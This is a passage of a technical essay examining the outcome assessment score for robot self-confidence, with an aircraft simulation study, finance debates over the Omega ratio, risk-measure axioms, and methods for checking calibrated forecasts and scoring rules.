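Classes also limit how much a disaster can count. Suppose "hits a pedestrian" is the lowest of three classes, below "late" and "on time", and the truck hits someone in one run out of 1,000 but is otherwise on time. The GOA score is 0.996, compared with 0.67 for the returns in the earlier pedestrian example. However, the limit also ensures that both moments always exist, so heavy tails can't leave the score undefined or drive it to -1. GOA achieves this by ignoring how large the losses in the worst class are, which is a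 serious omission if one fire can do a hundred times as much damage as another.

Published GOA scores also come on the two scales described earlier. Israelsen and Ahmed allow each of the framework's factors its own scale, as long as it's clear which direction means more confidence. Readers can interpret a single score if they know the direction, but they need more than that to compare two scores.

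### The aircraft study

Conlon and colleagues (2025) tested GOA on a simulated 2.6-kilogram fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan. Small crews launch such aircraft by hand to look at nearby sites. Their operators may have little training (ten days for one model that soldiers use) and may not know how well the aircraft flies in bad weather.

The aircraft planned with a learned world model, a recurrent neural network. The network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random actions in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and learned to predict ten one-second steps ahead. Its 18 state variables included the aircraft's position and speed, the wind and the battery level. The planner used the network to replan at every step.

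The aircraft had six targets to visit in a 60-second mission, and a visit counted only if it passed within 25 metres of the target. The software ran 25 rollouts in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7.07 metres per second. For each condition, it scored three outcomes: the battery level at the end (101 classes, from 0% to 100%), the time to the first target (61 classes, from 60 seconds down to 0) and the number of targets visited (seven classes, from none to six).

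A score based on returns would have been of little use here, because a threshold on the return would have been little more than a threshold on the number of targets. Each target was worth 10 points, while the weights for avoiding a crash and for saving the battery were 0.01 and 0.004 per step. Over 60 steps, the battery reward could add at most 0.24 points. As printed, its formula gives the reward whenever the battery level is zero or more, which is always true.

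| Outcome | Calm: mean (standard deviation) | Windy: mean (standard deviation) | Confidence profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) | Both above 0.5 for a minimum of 10% and below -0.5 for 70%; calm higher in between |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) | Both -1 for limits under 10 s and 1 for limits over 20 s; calm slightly higher |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | Calm drops from 1 to -1 between three and four targets; windy falls gradually |

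The aircraft flew smooth paths in calm air and nearly always visited three targets, but in the wind its paths wandered and it visited between zero and four. The score profiles for the two conditions cross at four targets, a number the aircraft sometimes reached in the wind but not in calm air. Conlon and colleagues still class both scores at that point as very low.

The profiles can be used to answer a supervisor's questions about the planner's confidence. Confidence in finishing with at least 40% of the battery is "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in the wind. Confidence in reaching a target within 20 seconds is "very good" in both conditions. Confidence in visiting at least three targets is "very good" in calm air and "an even chance" in the wind.

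The battery answers express more certainty than the forecasts justify. If the battery levels were normally distributed with the published means and standard deviations, the scores would be about 0.6 and -0.6. The aircraft would meet the 40% minimum in about 70% of calm flights and 29% of windy ones.

The timing profile contains either a mistake or a loose approximation. Some windy flights reached their first target only in the last few seconds, and some apparently visited no target at all. Any such flight counts against the score for a 20-second limit, so that score can't be exactly 1. Conlon and colleagues don't explain how they classify a flight that never reaches a target.

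The "+1" makes a real difference to target scores. Suppose that, out of 25 windy flights, one visits no targets, three visit one, seven visit two, ten visit three and four visit four. This invented set has nearly the published mean and standard deviation. With the threshold at three targets, the discrete formula gives (18 - 16)/(18 + 16) = 0.06, which agrees with "an even chance". Without the "+1", the score would be (4 - 16)/(4 + 16) = -0.6, or "very bad". The "+1" hardly matters for battery scores, which have 101 classes. Target and battery scores therefore aren't quite comparable, even within one study.

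The number of classes also affects the score for the battery. Conlon and colleagues mention that a designer could use just two, 0-50% and 51-100%. For the windy flights, the same bell curve gives a score of about -0.7 with two classes and about -0.9 with 101. Trying other classes or outcomes takes almost no extra computation, because the software can reuse the same rollouts.

The comparison between calm and windy flights is fair because only the wind changed, while the aircraft, targets, time limit, classes and thresholds stayed the same. It shows that GOA scores move in the expected direction when conditions worsen. Conlon and colleagues call the better performance in calm air "expected and obvious". But the study compared two versions of one task, not different missions, robots or reward functions, so it provides no evidence that a score of 0.5 on one task means the same as 0.5 on another.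 GOA scores also depend partly on the rewards. A planner that earns 10 points for a target and almost nothing for saving power will use up its battery, and the battery score will reflect that.

It is also unclear how far the study tested the learned model. In the text, Gazebo generates the rollouts and the learned model chooses the actions, but the method diagram shows the learned model generating the rollouts. If they came from Gazebo, errors in the learned model could make the aircraft fly badly but could not make the forecast wrong. The study included no live flights or human supervisors, and 25 rollouts can easily miss a rare failure.

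*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) comes closer to comparing tasks. In it, a simulated robot picks whichever of three delivery goals has the highest GOA score. The three deliveries used the same kinds of outcome and the same cargo, so most of the difficulties described here don't arise.

### A procedure for comparing two tasks

For tasks that have less in common, the designer has to create the common ground:

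1. Write one list of outcome classes that fits both tasks, with no gaps or overlaps. Keep the same number of classes for both, even if some are empty for one of them.
2. Ask someone who knows both tasks whether each step down the list is about equally serious.
3. Give the thresholds the same meaning, not the same number. If one customer expects delivery in ten steps and another in 40, "on time" is a fair threshold for both and "within 20 steps" isn't.
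4. Use the same order, steepness, scale and number of rollouts, and choose each time limit by the same rule.
5. Compute both scores, then merge or split some classes and see whether the order of the tasks changes.
6. Report the stakes separately, in a unit that the tasks share.

Suppose the truck can deliver either doughnuts or medicine. The classes are lost (1), late (2) and on time (3), and the threshold is "on time". The figures are invented.

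| | Doughnuts | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 80% | 82% |
| Late | 15% | 10% |
| Lost | 5% | 8% |
| GOA score | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Value of the load | $300 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss of cargo | $15 | $3,200 |

The scores are equal, but the truck is more likely to lose the medicine, and the expected loss is more than 200 times as large. That figure doesn't include the effects on patients who don't get the medicine.

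Regrouping the classes can break the tie in either direction. Merging "late" and "lost" gives the doughnuts a score of 0.60 and the medicine 0.64. Adding a class for damaged loads between "late" and "lost" gives the doughnuts 0.45 and the medicine 0.41, even though no run ends in the new class. Since the order depends on a grouping choice unrelated to the truck, the dispatcher should ignore small differences between the scores and decide from the rows for lost loads and their cost.

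## How the score ranks plans, and the alternatives

A planner with several possible plans can score each one and show the results to the dispatcher, who will probably assume that the highest-scoring plan is the best. Israelsen and colleagues want this assumption to be roughly true, so they require the score to be linked to the planner's own expected value.

### A higher expected return can have a lower score

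For a fixed task and a fixed standard, they say that one policy should ideally score at least as high as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high. They suggest testing this by deliberately weakening the policy of an agent known to be competent and seeing whether the score falls.

The order-1 score doesn't meet this requirement. With a threshold of 0, a plan that is certain to return 10 has no shortfall, so it scores 1. The toy distribution (+500 with probability 0.9, -1500 with probability 0.1) scores only 0.5, although its mean of 300 is 30 times as high. As Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2023) state in *Comparative risk aversion vs. threshold choice in the Omega ratio*, any sure return above the threshold has an infinite ratio, so it ranks above every plan with a finite ratio, however high that plan's mean.

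A different formula wouldn't help, so the requirement has to be dropped. If the requirement held exactly, two policies with equal expected values would always have equal scores, and the score would just be the expected value on another scale. It couldn't distinguish the long detour, the toy plan and the exposed route, which all have a mean of 300, and the second measure was meant to do that.

This also weakens the claim that a low score from an optimal policy shows that the task is hard, because the policy with the highest expected value may not have the highest score. Suppose the truck could wait for a police escort and then always arrive after nine penalised steps, for a return of +100 and a score of 1. A planner that maximises expected return would still choose the toy plan and report a score of 0.5. The dispatcher might then decide that the roads were too dangerous, although a safe plan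 was available.

Some weaker conditions survive. The order-1 score is positive exactly when the mean return is above the threshold, so a plan with a mean above the threshold always outscores a plan with a mean below it. For finer comparisons, it helps to rewrite the ratio. The mean identity says that UPM = LPM + E[Z] - z*, and dividing by the LPM gives

UPM/LPM = 1 + (E[Z] - z*)/LPM.

For the toy plan at a threshold of 0, this is 1 + 300/150 = 3. A plan can't score lower than another if its mean is above the threshold and at least as high as the other's, and its LPM is no larger. The sure return of 10 has an LPM of zero, which is the only reason it outscores the toy plan.

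### Plans that are better at every level

Sometimes one plan is better than another whatever the user's attitude to risk. Plan A dominates plan B in the first-order sense if, for every level of return, A is at least as likely as B to exceed it. For example, if a faster engine raised the return of the toy plan's arrivals from +500 to +600 and left the captures unchanged, the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.57.

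A plan that dominates another in this sense never has a lower score. Its mean is at least as high and its LPM is no larger, so if its mean is above the threshold, the formula gives the result at once. If its mean is below the threshold, the fraction in the formula is negative, and a smaller LPM would make it more negative. It is then easier to turn the ratio upside down:

LPM/UPM = 1 + (z* - E[Z])/UPM.

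The dominating plan's mean is closer to the threshold and its upper partial moment (UPM) is no smaller than the other plan's, so its ratio of lower partial moment (LPM) to UPM can't be higher and its score can't be lower. The same holds at every order, because raising a return never reduces the upper moment or increases the lower one.

The Sharpe ratio can score a clearly worse investment above a better one. Caporin, Costola and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*. One investment returns -1%, 1% or 5%, with probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%. Another is identical except that its best return is 3%. The second has a higher Sharpe ratio (1.30 against 1.16) because its returns vary less. At a threshold of 0, the order-1 score ranks them correctly, with 0.93 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

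### What added spread does

Most real choices are less clear-cut, because one plan is steadier and the other has better best cases. The simplest example adds variation while keeping the mean fixed. When the toy plan's truck arrives, it now does so equally often after one penalised step (+900) or nine (+100), instead of always after five. The captures stay the same and the mean is still 300.

| Step limit | Threshold | Score, steady arrivals | Score, variable arrivals |
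|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | +200 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +300 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | +400 | -0.36 | -0.18 |

Added spread can increase the LPM but never reduce it. When two equally likely returns move apart by equal amounts, the lower one adds at least as much shortfall as the higher one removes. The gap between the mean and the threshold doesn't change. When the mean is above the threshold, dividing that gap by a larger LPM lowers the ratio. When the mean is below the threshold, the gap is negative, so a larger LPM raises the ratio toward zero. With a ten-step limit, the score stays the same because even the nine-step arrivals are on time.

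For a robot that is expected to fall short, a more erratic plan can therefore score higher. A gamble may be reasonable when it is the only way to meet a strict limit, but in the bottom row the variable plan scores higher even though it meets the six-step limit in only 45% of runs, compared with 90% for the steady plan. At the same limit, the long detour scores -1 because it always arrives one step late, while the exposed route scores -0.13, although the gang takes the load in 30% of runs. A dispatcher who would still get some value from a slightly late delivery should prefer the detour.

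The same effect can explain why the aircraft's score profiles for calm and windy flights crossed at four targets, although the aircraft did worse in the wind on average.

Balder and Schweizer, in *Risk aversion vs. the Omega ratio*, recommend discarding any ratio below 1, as analysts do with a negative Sharpe ratio. For a robot, that means using a negative score to warn that the plan's mean predicted reward is below the user's standard, not to rank plans. They also recommend setting the threshold at the expected return of a benchmark, which for the truck could be a human driver's average return on the same roads.

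A plan dominates another in the second-order sense if everyone who prefers more reward to less and dislikes risk would choose it, or equivalently, if its LPM is no larger than the other plan's at any threshold. Klar and Müller (2018) prove in *On Consistency of the Omega Ratio with Stochastic Dominance Rules* that the dominating plan has at least as high a ratio at every threshold up to its own mean. Above the dominating plan's mean, the order can reverse.

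One of their examples compares two plans whose rewards follow bell curves. On the truck's scale, the first has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 200, and the second has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 50. The second plan is better on average and steadier, and it scores higher at every threshold up to 333. But at a threshold of 400 it scores -0.99, while the first scores -0.86.

### Does a lower threshold mean more caution?

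Some practitioners set the threshold according to risk appetite, choosing a lower one for more cautious users. Balter and colleagues tested this idea by calculating a risk premium, the guaranteed amount that restores a plan's original ratio after a small risk is added. If a lower threshold does reflect more caution, the premium should fall as the threshold rises.

For a bell curve, the premium shrinks as the threshold rises toward the mean. Suppose a plan's returns have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the extra risk is independent noise with a standard deviation of 20. By Balter and colleagues' approximation, the premium is 12 points at a threshold of -300, 6 points at 0 and 2 points at +200. It is zero when the threshold equals the mean, because every plan with that mean then has a ratio of 1.

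The pattern doesn't hold when returns have heavy tails. If they follow a Student's t-distribution with the same mean, a scale of 100 and three degrees of freedom, the premium is about 0.6 points at -300, rises to 1.2 near +127 and then falls to zero at +300. A user who chose a very low threshold to be cautious would get a ranking that required less compensation for the extra risk. A confidence profile still shows the score at each threshold, but when the lower tail is heavy, moving left along the profile doesn't always mean becoming more cautious.

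### The dispute over Omega in finance

The reversal above the mean caused a long argument in finance. Fong (2016) concluded in *Stochastic dominance and the omega ratio* that Omega, unlike the Sharpe ratio, is consistent with second-order dominance. Caporin and colleagues argued that in general it is not. They compared two funds whose daily returns follow bell curves with the same mean, one twice as volatile as the other. When the threshold equals the mean, both funds have an Omega of 1, so the measure does not reflect the difference in risk. With a higher threshold, the riskier fund ranks first.

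They also objected that Omega's trade-off between risk and return changes with the threshold. In their simulations, one extra percentage point of return made up for one extra point of volatility when the threshold was 0, and for four when it was 10%. For a robot, a stricter deadline therefore changes how heavily the score penalizes risk as well as how fast the truck must be.

Klar and Müller's theorem settles most of the disagreement. Fong's conclusion holds for thresholds up to the better fund's mean, and the objection applies above it. In their review *Omega Compatibility*, Bernard, Caporin and colleagues (2023), who include two of the original critics, accept a version of this but add that Omega fails a stricter test, which requires a strictly less risky plan to have a strictly higher ratio. Sometimes the ratios only tie, as they do for the two trucks with a ten-step limit.

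This may matter little to investors in practice. Caporin and colleagues found that Omega and the Sharpe ratio gave very similar results on real market data, and they acknowledge that an investor would probably consider only funds with an Omega ratio well above 1. A dispatcher may not be able to be that selective. Even the optimal policy in the 10,000-rollout example had a negative score, so difficult robot tasks often fall in the range that investors can avoid.

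Another criticism of the gain-loss ratio is that its best attainable value is infinite in some standard models of share prices. Caporin and colleagues report that Biagini and Pınar called it a poor performance measure for this reason in 2013. A planner that chose plans by the highest score would have a similar problem, since every plan without a simulated shortfall would tie at 1. Israelsen and colleagues avoid this by using the score only to report on a policy that the planner has already chosen.

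### Axioms for a good measure

Instead of testing formulas one at a time, some researchers start with the rules that any good measure should obey. Cherny and Madan did this in 2009 with the acceptability index. Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Metrics*, summarise its four rules. For returns measured from the threshold, they are:

- Monotonicity: a plan that returns at least as much in every case has at least as high an index.
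- Quasiconcavity: a mixture of two plans has an index at least as high as the lower of the two.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all the returns by the same positive number doesn't change the index.
- The Fatou property: a technical rule about limits of sequences of plans.

Omega breaks the second rule, as an example with two trucks shows. Suppose the gang always watches one of two roads, each with probability 0.5. A full load earns 90 on the unwatched road and loses 110 on the watched one. Sending the full load down either road gives a UPM of 45, an LPM of 55 and a score of -0.1. Sending a truck with half the load down each road always gives a total of -10 and a score of -1. If the payoffs were +110 and -90 instead, either road alone would score 0.1, and splitting the load would give a sure +10 and a score of 1. Splitting the load removes the risk in both cases, but it lowers the score when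 the mean is below the threshold.

The gain-loss ratio that satisfies all four rules is G = (E[Z] - z*)/LPM, set to zero when the mean is not above the threshold. Bernardo and Ledoit's original ratio was the same as Omega. When the mean is above the threshold, G equals Omega minus 1 and the order-1 score equals G/(G + 2). The toy plan's G is 2. A designer can therefore satisfy all four rules by reporting every negative score as 0. This also follows Balder and Schweizer's advice, but the score no longer shows how far a plan falls short.

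Hitaj and colleagues propose a looser class, ranking metrics, that need only satisfy monotonicity and a weaker mixing rule. Under this rule, a mixture of a risky plan and a sure return must rank at least as high as the lower-ranked of the two. Omega satisfies this rule. A sure return below the threshold has a ratio of 0, so no mixture can rank lower. Mixing in a sure return above the threshold shrinks all the margins in the same proportion, which doesn't affect the ratio, and adds a fixed bonus to every run, which can't lower it.

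The papers differ on how to score a plan that always lands exactly on the threshold, where the formula gives 0/0. Hitaj and colleagues set the ratio to infinity, while Balter and colleagues set it to 1. A truck that always arrives on the last permitted step would score 1 under the first convention and 0 under the second. The software's designer has to choose a convention, and a dispatcher who counts the last permitted step as on time would expect a score of 1.

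Risk measures, which give an amount in reward units instead of a grade, have a separate set of axioms. Wagner and Uryasev list four rules that a risk measure must satisfy to be called coherent. Adding a sure 100 points to a plan's return reduces its risk by 100. Doubling every return doubles the risk. The risk of two plans together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. A plan that does at least as well as another in every case has no more risk than the other.

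Majumdar and Pavone argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that robots should use risk measures that satisfy these rules and two more. The first is that risk should depend only on the probabilities of the different costs. The second is that when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum should equal the sum of their risks. They warn that some measures common in robotics break the rules. For example, the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance can rate a plan as riskier than another that costs more in every case.

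The outcome assessment score isn't a coherent risk measure and isn't meant to be one. Adding 100 points to every return doesn't change it by 100, and doubling all the margins leaves it the same. But the threshold at which a plan reaches a given score is an expectile, and Wagner and Uryasev note that the negative of an expectile is coherent for levels up to 0.5, which correspond to scores of 0 or more. So if a robot reports the strictest threshold it can meet with a score of 0.5, the negative of that threshold is a coherent risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone's rule about costs that rise and fall together would still exclude every expectile except the mean.

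### Other ways to summarise the distribution

Several simpler summaries are alternatives to the score. The success probability is the share of runs that meet the threshold. The 5% quantile is the lowest return left after setting aside the worst 5% of runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% is the average return over the worst 10% of runs. In finance, such a quantile is called value at risk, and analysts usually state it and CVaR as losses, with the sign reversed. The table uses a threshold of 0 for the measures that need one.

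| Summary | Question it answers | Long detour | Toy plan | Exposed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | How often will the truck meet the limit? | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Mean return | What will many runs earn on average? | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 5% quantile | How low can the return go, apart from the worst 5% of runs? | 300 | -1500 | -1100 |
| CVaR at 10% | How bad is the worst tenth of runs, on average? | 300 | -1500 | -1100 |
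| Score, order 0 | How far do successes outnumber failures? | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Score, order 1 | How far do margins outweigh shortfalls? | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Score, order 2 | How far do they if large ones count extra? | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Every summary except the mean ranks the detour first, but their rankings of the other two plans differ. The toy plan has the higher success probability and the higher scores at orders 0 and 1, while the exposed route does better on the quantile, CVaR and the order-2 score. Captures make up the entire worst tenth of outcomes in both plans, so CVaR at 10% reflects how bad a capture is but not how often one happens. CVaR at 30% also reflects the difference in frequency, which reverses the order, with -167 for the toy plan and -1100 for the exposed route.

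Balter and colleagues point out that four of these measures form two pairs. One pair is the probability of reaching a chosen return and the quantile, which is the return reached with a chosen probability. The other pair is the score and the expectile.

Quantiles are easy to explain but can change abruptly. If the toy plan's chance of capture were 5.1%, its 5% quantile would be -1500, but at 4.9% it would be +500. CVaR at 10% would move only from -520 to -480. A quantile can also leave out a rare danger. In the pedestrian example, where one run in 1,000 returns -100,000, the 5% quantile is +500, the same as if the truck never hit anyone. CVaR at 10% is -505, because it averages the crashes with only the arrivals in the worst tenth of runs.

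Quantiles also break the rule about combining risks. Suppose the gang catches each of two trucks with probability 4%, independently, and the other returns are as before. Each truck's 5% quantile is +500, so the two add up to +1000. The 5% quantile of the combined return is -1000, because the chance that the gang catches at least one truck is 7.8%. CVaR at 5% is -1100 for each truck, which adds up to -2200, and -1064 for the pair, so CVaR rates the pair as less risky than the sum of its parts.

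CVaR is in reward units, so the user needs to know the reward scale to interpret it, and it doesn't show whether the plan will meet the user's threshold. It also averages the worst losses, so a tail heavy enough to make the LPM infinite makes CVaR infinite too. The success probability and the quantiles exist for every distribution.

### When to report the chance of success instead

Some robots report the success probability directly. In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, Frasca and Scheutz describe a robot that simulates a task and reports how likely it is to succeed, where it is most likely to fail and how long the task should take. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao and colleagues, describes a robot that checks whether the assumptions behind its algorithms still hold and uses the results to predict success or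 failure.

A success probability p contains the same information as the order-0 score, which is 2p - 1, but "90%" needs less explanation than "0.8". The probability is better to report when the result is a plain yes or no, such as whether a robot arm has put a part in its slot. Israelsen and colleagues recommend order 0 when the margin matters less than the chance of meeting the threshold. The success probability is also better when the failures are about equally bad, or when nobody can justify the reward scale. The truck's rewards are arbitrary, so its dispatcher would probably learn more from the chance of arriving on time and the chance of losing the load than from the order-1 score. The success probability is also safer for comparing plans that are expected to fall short, if a near miss is worth nothing.

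The order-1 score is more useful when the returns have a real unit, such as money, and the failures vary in size. Suppose a courier robot earns $5 for each delivery on time and is late 10% of the time. Its success probability is 90% however much a late delivery costs, but its score is 0.96 if a late delivery costs $1 and 0.06 if it costs $40.

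## Checking the score against what happens

A score can fail in three ways, and each needs its own check. The predicted returns may not match the returns the robot actually earns, the reported score may differ from the score of those real returns, and even a correct score may not improve anyone's decisions. The reported score can be right even when the forecast is badly wrong. For example, a model that predicts +300 or -100 with equal probability gives a score of 0.5 at a threshold of 0. If the real returns follow the toy distribution (+500 with probability 0.9, -1500 with probability 0.1), the correct score is also 0.5.

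### The truck simulations

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on the simulated delivery truck, using an optimal policy and a threshold of 0. In their histogram of 10,000 runs, arrivals and captures form separate peaks, with slightly more captures, so the score was negative. Because the policy was optimal, they attributed the negative score to the difficulty of the roads and starting positions.

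The truck then made 1,000 runs on each of three road networks, with the same rewards. On the first network, the truck can't reach the goal without being caught, so the score shows no chance of success. The second has few routes to the goal, and the truck depends on the gang moving the right way, so the score is higher but still poor. The third has several routes and escape roads, and its score is much higher. With a policy from a solver that had not converged, every return on the third network was negative and the score fell to -1. That score correctly predicts the outcome, but a dispatcher who saw only the score might blame the roads instead of the policy.

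These results show that the score rises as the roads get easier, but not that it is accurate, because the same simulator produces both the forecast and the outcomes. If the real gang drives faster than the simulated one, the score will be too high. Israelsen and colleagues compare this problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill overestimate their ability, and call for objective measures of both the forecasts and the later performance.

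### Testing the predicted distribution

A real run produces only one return to compare with the predicted distribution. If the planner forecasts a 10% chance of capture and the gang catches the truck, the forecast may still be right. A test therefore needs many runs, each with its own forecast.

One test is to count how many real returns fall inside a predicted interval. Suppose a courier robot gives an 80% interval for its return before each of 20 deliveries. If the forecasts are right, about 16 returns should fall inside. The chance of 12 or fewer is 3%, so that result would be good evidence that the intervals are wrong. The chance of 13 or fewer is 9%, so a count of 13 would be much weaker evidence.

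*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) shows how to use such counts to accept or reject a forecaster. Testing ten interval widths at the 5% level gives a correct forecaster up to a 40% chance of failing at least one test, so each test needs a significance level below 5%. With very large samples, the tests reject forecasters for errors too small to matter, unless the designer sets a tolerance in advance. Valentin also describes one-sided tests that reject intervals that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide. These tests are sensible for a robot that keeps its distance from a cliff, but they are less safe for the outcome assessment score, because too wide a forecast can make a bad plan look better.

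Intervals also work badly for the truck, because its returns fall into two groups. The central 80% interval of the toy distribution runs from -1500 to +500, so it would contain every return even if the gang caught the truck half the time.

The probability integral transform avoids this problem. For each real run, it records the fraction of the predicted distribution that lies at or below the actual return. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When a forecast puts a lump of probability on a single return, the tester picks a random value from the range the lump covers. Under the toy forecast, a capture gets a value between 0 and 0.1, and an arrival gets one between 0.1 and 1.

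Suppose the truck makes 100 deliveries with this forecast and the gang catches it 20 times. The lowest tenth of the scale then contains 20 values instead of the expected ten, while each of the other tenths contains about nine. If the forecast were correct, 20 or more captures would happen only 0.2% of the time. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), a U-shaped histogram of these values means the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump means they are too wide. An excess at the low end, as here, means they are too optimistic.

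For a forecast made of K rollouts, the tester can rank the real return among the simulated ones. All K + 1 ranks should be equally common. According to *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (2020), a paper on wind forecasts, the real value should therefore lie between the lowest and highest simulated values with probability (K - 1)/(K + 1), which is 92% for 25 rollouts. Even with a perfect world model, about one real run in 26 will be worse than all 25 rollouts.

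An even spread doesn't prove that each forecast is right. If the chance of capture is 2% on half the roads and 18% on the other half, a planner that always predicts 10% will pass the test overall. Valentin suggests testing forecasts separately according to how uncertain they are, but these forecasts are all equally uncertain, so the tester would have to group the runs by road.

The test can also miss the size of a loss. Suppose real captures happen as often as predicted but return -15,000 instead of -1,500. A histogram with ten bars would still look flat, because the captures would fill the lowest bar with the expected 10% of values. But the real LPM would be ten times what was predicted, and the real score would be -0.54 instead of 0.5.

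### Correcting a forecast with past runs

*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) uses past runs to correct a forecast as well as to test it. The method estimates the probability that a robot's total reward will fall within a range chosen by the user, so that the robot can alert the user if this probability gets too low. To correct a predicted probability p that the total reward will be below some level, the method takes a separate set of n calibration runs, counts those whose transform values were below p, divides the count by n + 1 and adds 1/(2n + 2).

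For example, if 20 of 99 past values were below 0.1, the toy plan's 10% chance of capture becomes 20/100 + 1/200 = 20.5%. With the same two returns, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.13.

Guyer and Dietterich found that the corrected probabilities were well calibrated in the game StarCraft 2 and in a simulation of invasive species management. The guarantee is an average over runs that resemble the calibration runs, so it may not hold for a particular starting state. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) gives related intervals for a policy's return, with proven limits on how often the return falls outside them.

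*Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) uses the transform to reweight a forecast's samples. For a planner, this would mean changing how much each rollout counts. Reweighting can correct the predicted frequency of captures, but it can't add a loss that no rollout contained.

### Recent comparisons with real robots

Acharya and colleagues' learned-model forecasts predicted success in simulated tasks. Newer studies compare world models with real robots, but mostly on success rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video world model predicted the results of six policies in 90 sessions each. GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983 across the policies.

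That is strong evidence that the model can rank policies, but it doesn't show that the model predicts individual runs correctly. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports both kinds of result, for seven policies in 15 sessions each. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of only 4.8 percentage points, but the model reproduced only a third of the real successes. The published percentages imply the following counts:

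| | Model predicted success | Model predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 3 | 6 |
| Real failure | 7 | 89 |

The model predicted ten successes and the robots achieved nine, but only three of the predicted successes occurred. A supervisor who approved jobs based on these forecasts would have approved seven that failed.

Errors also largely cancelled out in the simulator tests of *DreamTrue*, where the average bias across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty was only 0.4 percentage points. The baseline models were most clearly too optimistic where the policies rarely succeeded, which is where a warning would be most useful. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used a real robot, and both world models made the tasks look easier than they were, though there were only five real runs for each combination of task and policy.

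The studies with 90 and 15 sessions per policy gave their models the actions for each run in advance. A planner that assesses a job before starting it has to predict the actions too, so its forecasts may be less accurate than those in the studies.

### A scoring rule for the score

It is rarely practical to check a reported score by repeating the job many times and computing the score of the real returns, because traffic, weather and the gang's position change between runs. A scoring rule instead penalises each report after a single run, so the reports can come from many different jobs.

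Let x be the score that the robot reports before a run. Afterwards, let s be +1 if the return exceeded the threshold and -1 if it fell short. The penalty is

|Z - z*| (x - s)².

Averaged over the return distribution, successes contribute UPM × (1 - x)² and failures contribute LPM × (1 + x)². To find the report with the lowest average penalty, set the derivative with respect to x to zero:

-2 UPM (1 - x) + 2 LPM (1 + x) = 0, so x = (UPM - LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

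This is the order-1 score. The second derivative, 2(UPM + LPM), is positive, so the true score gives the minimum. For the toy distribution, the average penalties are:

| Report | From arrivals | From captures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true score) | 112.5 | 337.5 | 450 |
| 0.8 (order-0 score) | 18 | 486 | 504 |
| 1 (complete confidence) | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Any other report adds (UPM + LPM) times the square of its error to the penalty. A report of 0.8 is 0.3 too high, which adds 600 × 0.09 = 54. The remaining 450 comes from chance in the task, and no report can avoid it. The penalty is therefore useful only for comparing different reports on the same runs. Jobs with large margins dominate the total. If this is a problem, the tester can divide each job's penalty by a fixed amount, such as the reward for arriving, but must choose that amount before the run.

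Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some penalty of this kind is lowest, on average, only when the forecaster reports the true value. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves that a ratio of two expected values is elicitable if the quantity averaged in the denominator is always positive. The score is the expected value of Z - z* divided by the expected value of |Z - z*|, so it meets this condition except when a return equals the threshold exactly. The tester can ignore such runs because they add nothing to either expectation or to the penalty. Another theorem in the paper covers squared errors with weights that depend on the outcome, which here are (x - s)² weighted by the distance from the threshold.

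Gneiting also proves that CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, is not elicitable, meaning that no penalty of this kind can check a reported CVaR on its own. The outcome assessment score has the advantage that such a penalty can check it.

A penalty designed for one quantity can give a better score to wrong reports of another. In one of Gneiting's simulations, three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The one who always predicted 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96) than the one who knew the true expected price each day (0.97), because the median, not the mean, minimises expected absolute error.

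Israelsen and colleagues point to the Brier score as a way to check outcome assessments, but it has the same problem at order 1. The toy plan's score of 0.5 becomes 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a forecast probability of success, 0.75 has an expected Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.090 for the true probability of 0.9, so the Brier score would penalise a correct order-1 score. It suits order 0, where every run has a weight of 1 and the new penalty is exactly four times the Brier score. For GOA, the weights are z - z* + 1 for successes and z* - z for failures.

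### How rare failures limit the test

Reporting the true score gives the lowest average penalty, but a short test may contain no failures and so favor a score that is too high. In the earlier pedestrian example, the truck returns +500 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and -100,000 in the other, so its true score is 0.67. After a run without a crash, a report of 1 receives no penalty, while a report of 0.67 receives a penalty of about 56. After a crash, the penalty for reporting 1 is about 122,000 larger than the penalty for reporting 0.67, but about 2,200 runs without a crash offset that difference.

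| Real runs | Chance that a report of 1 has a lower penalty than the true score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

A company that compared two versions of its software over 100 deliveries would probably choose the overconfident one. To choose reliably, it would need thousands of deliveries, and would have to let the truck injure several people. Importance sampling can make crashes more common in a simulator, but not on real roads. Heavy-tailed losses also make the comparison unreliable, even when failures are common, because a single extreme run can decide the result.

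### Does acting on the score help?

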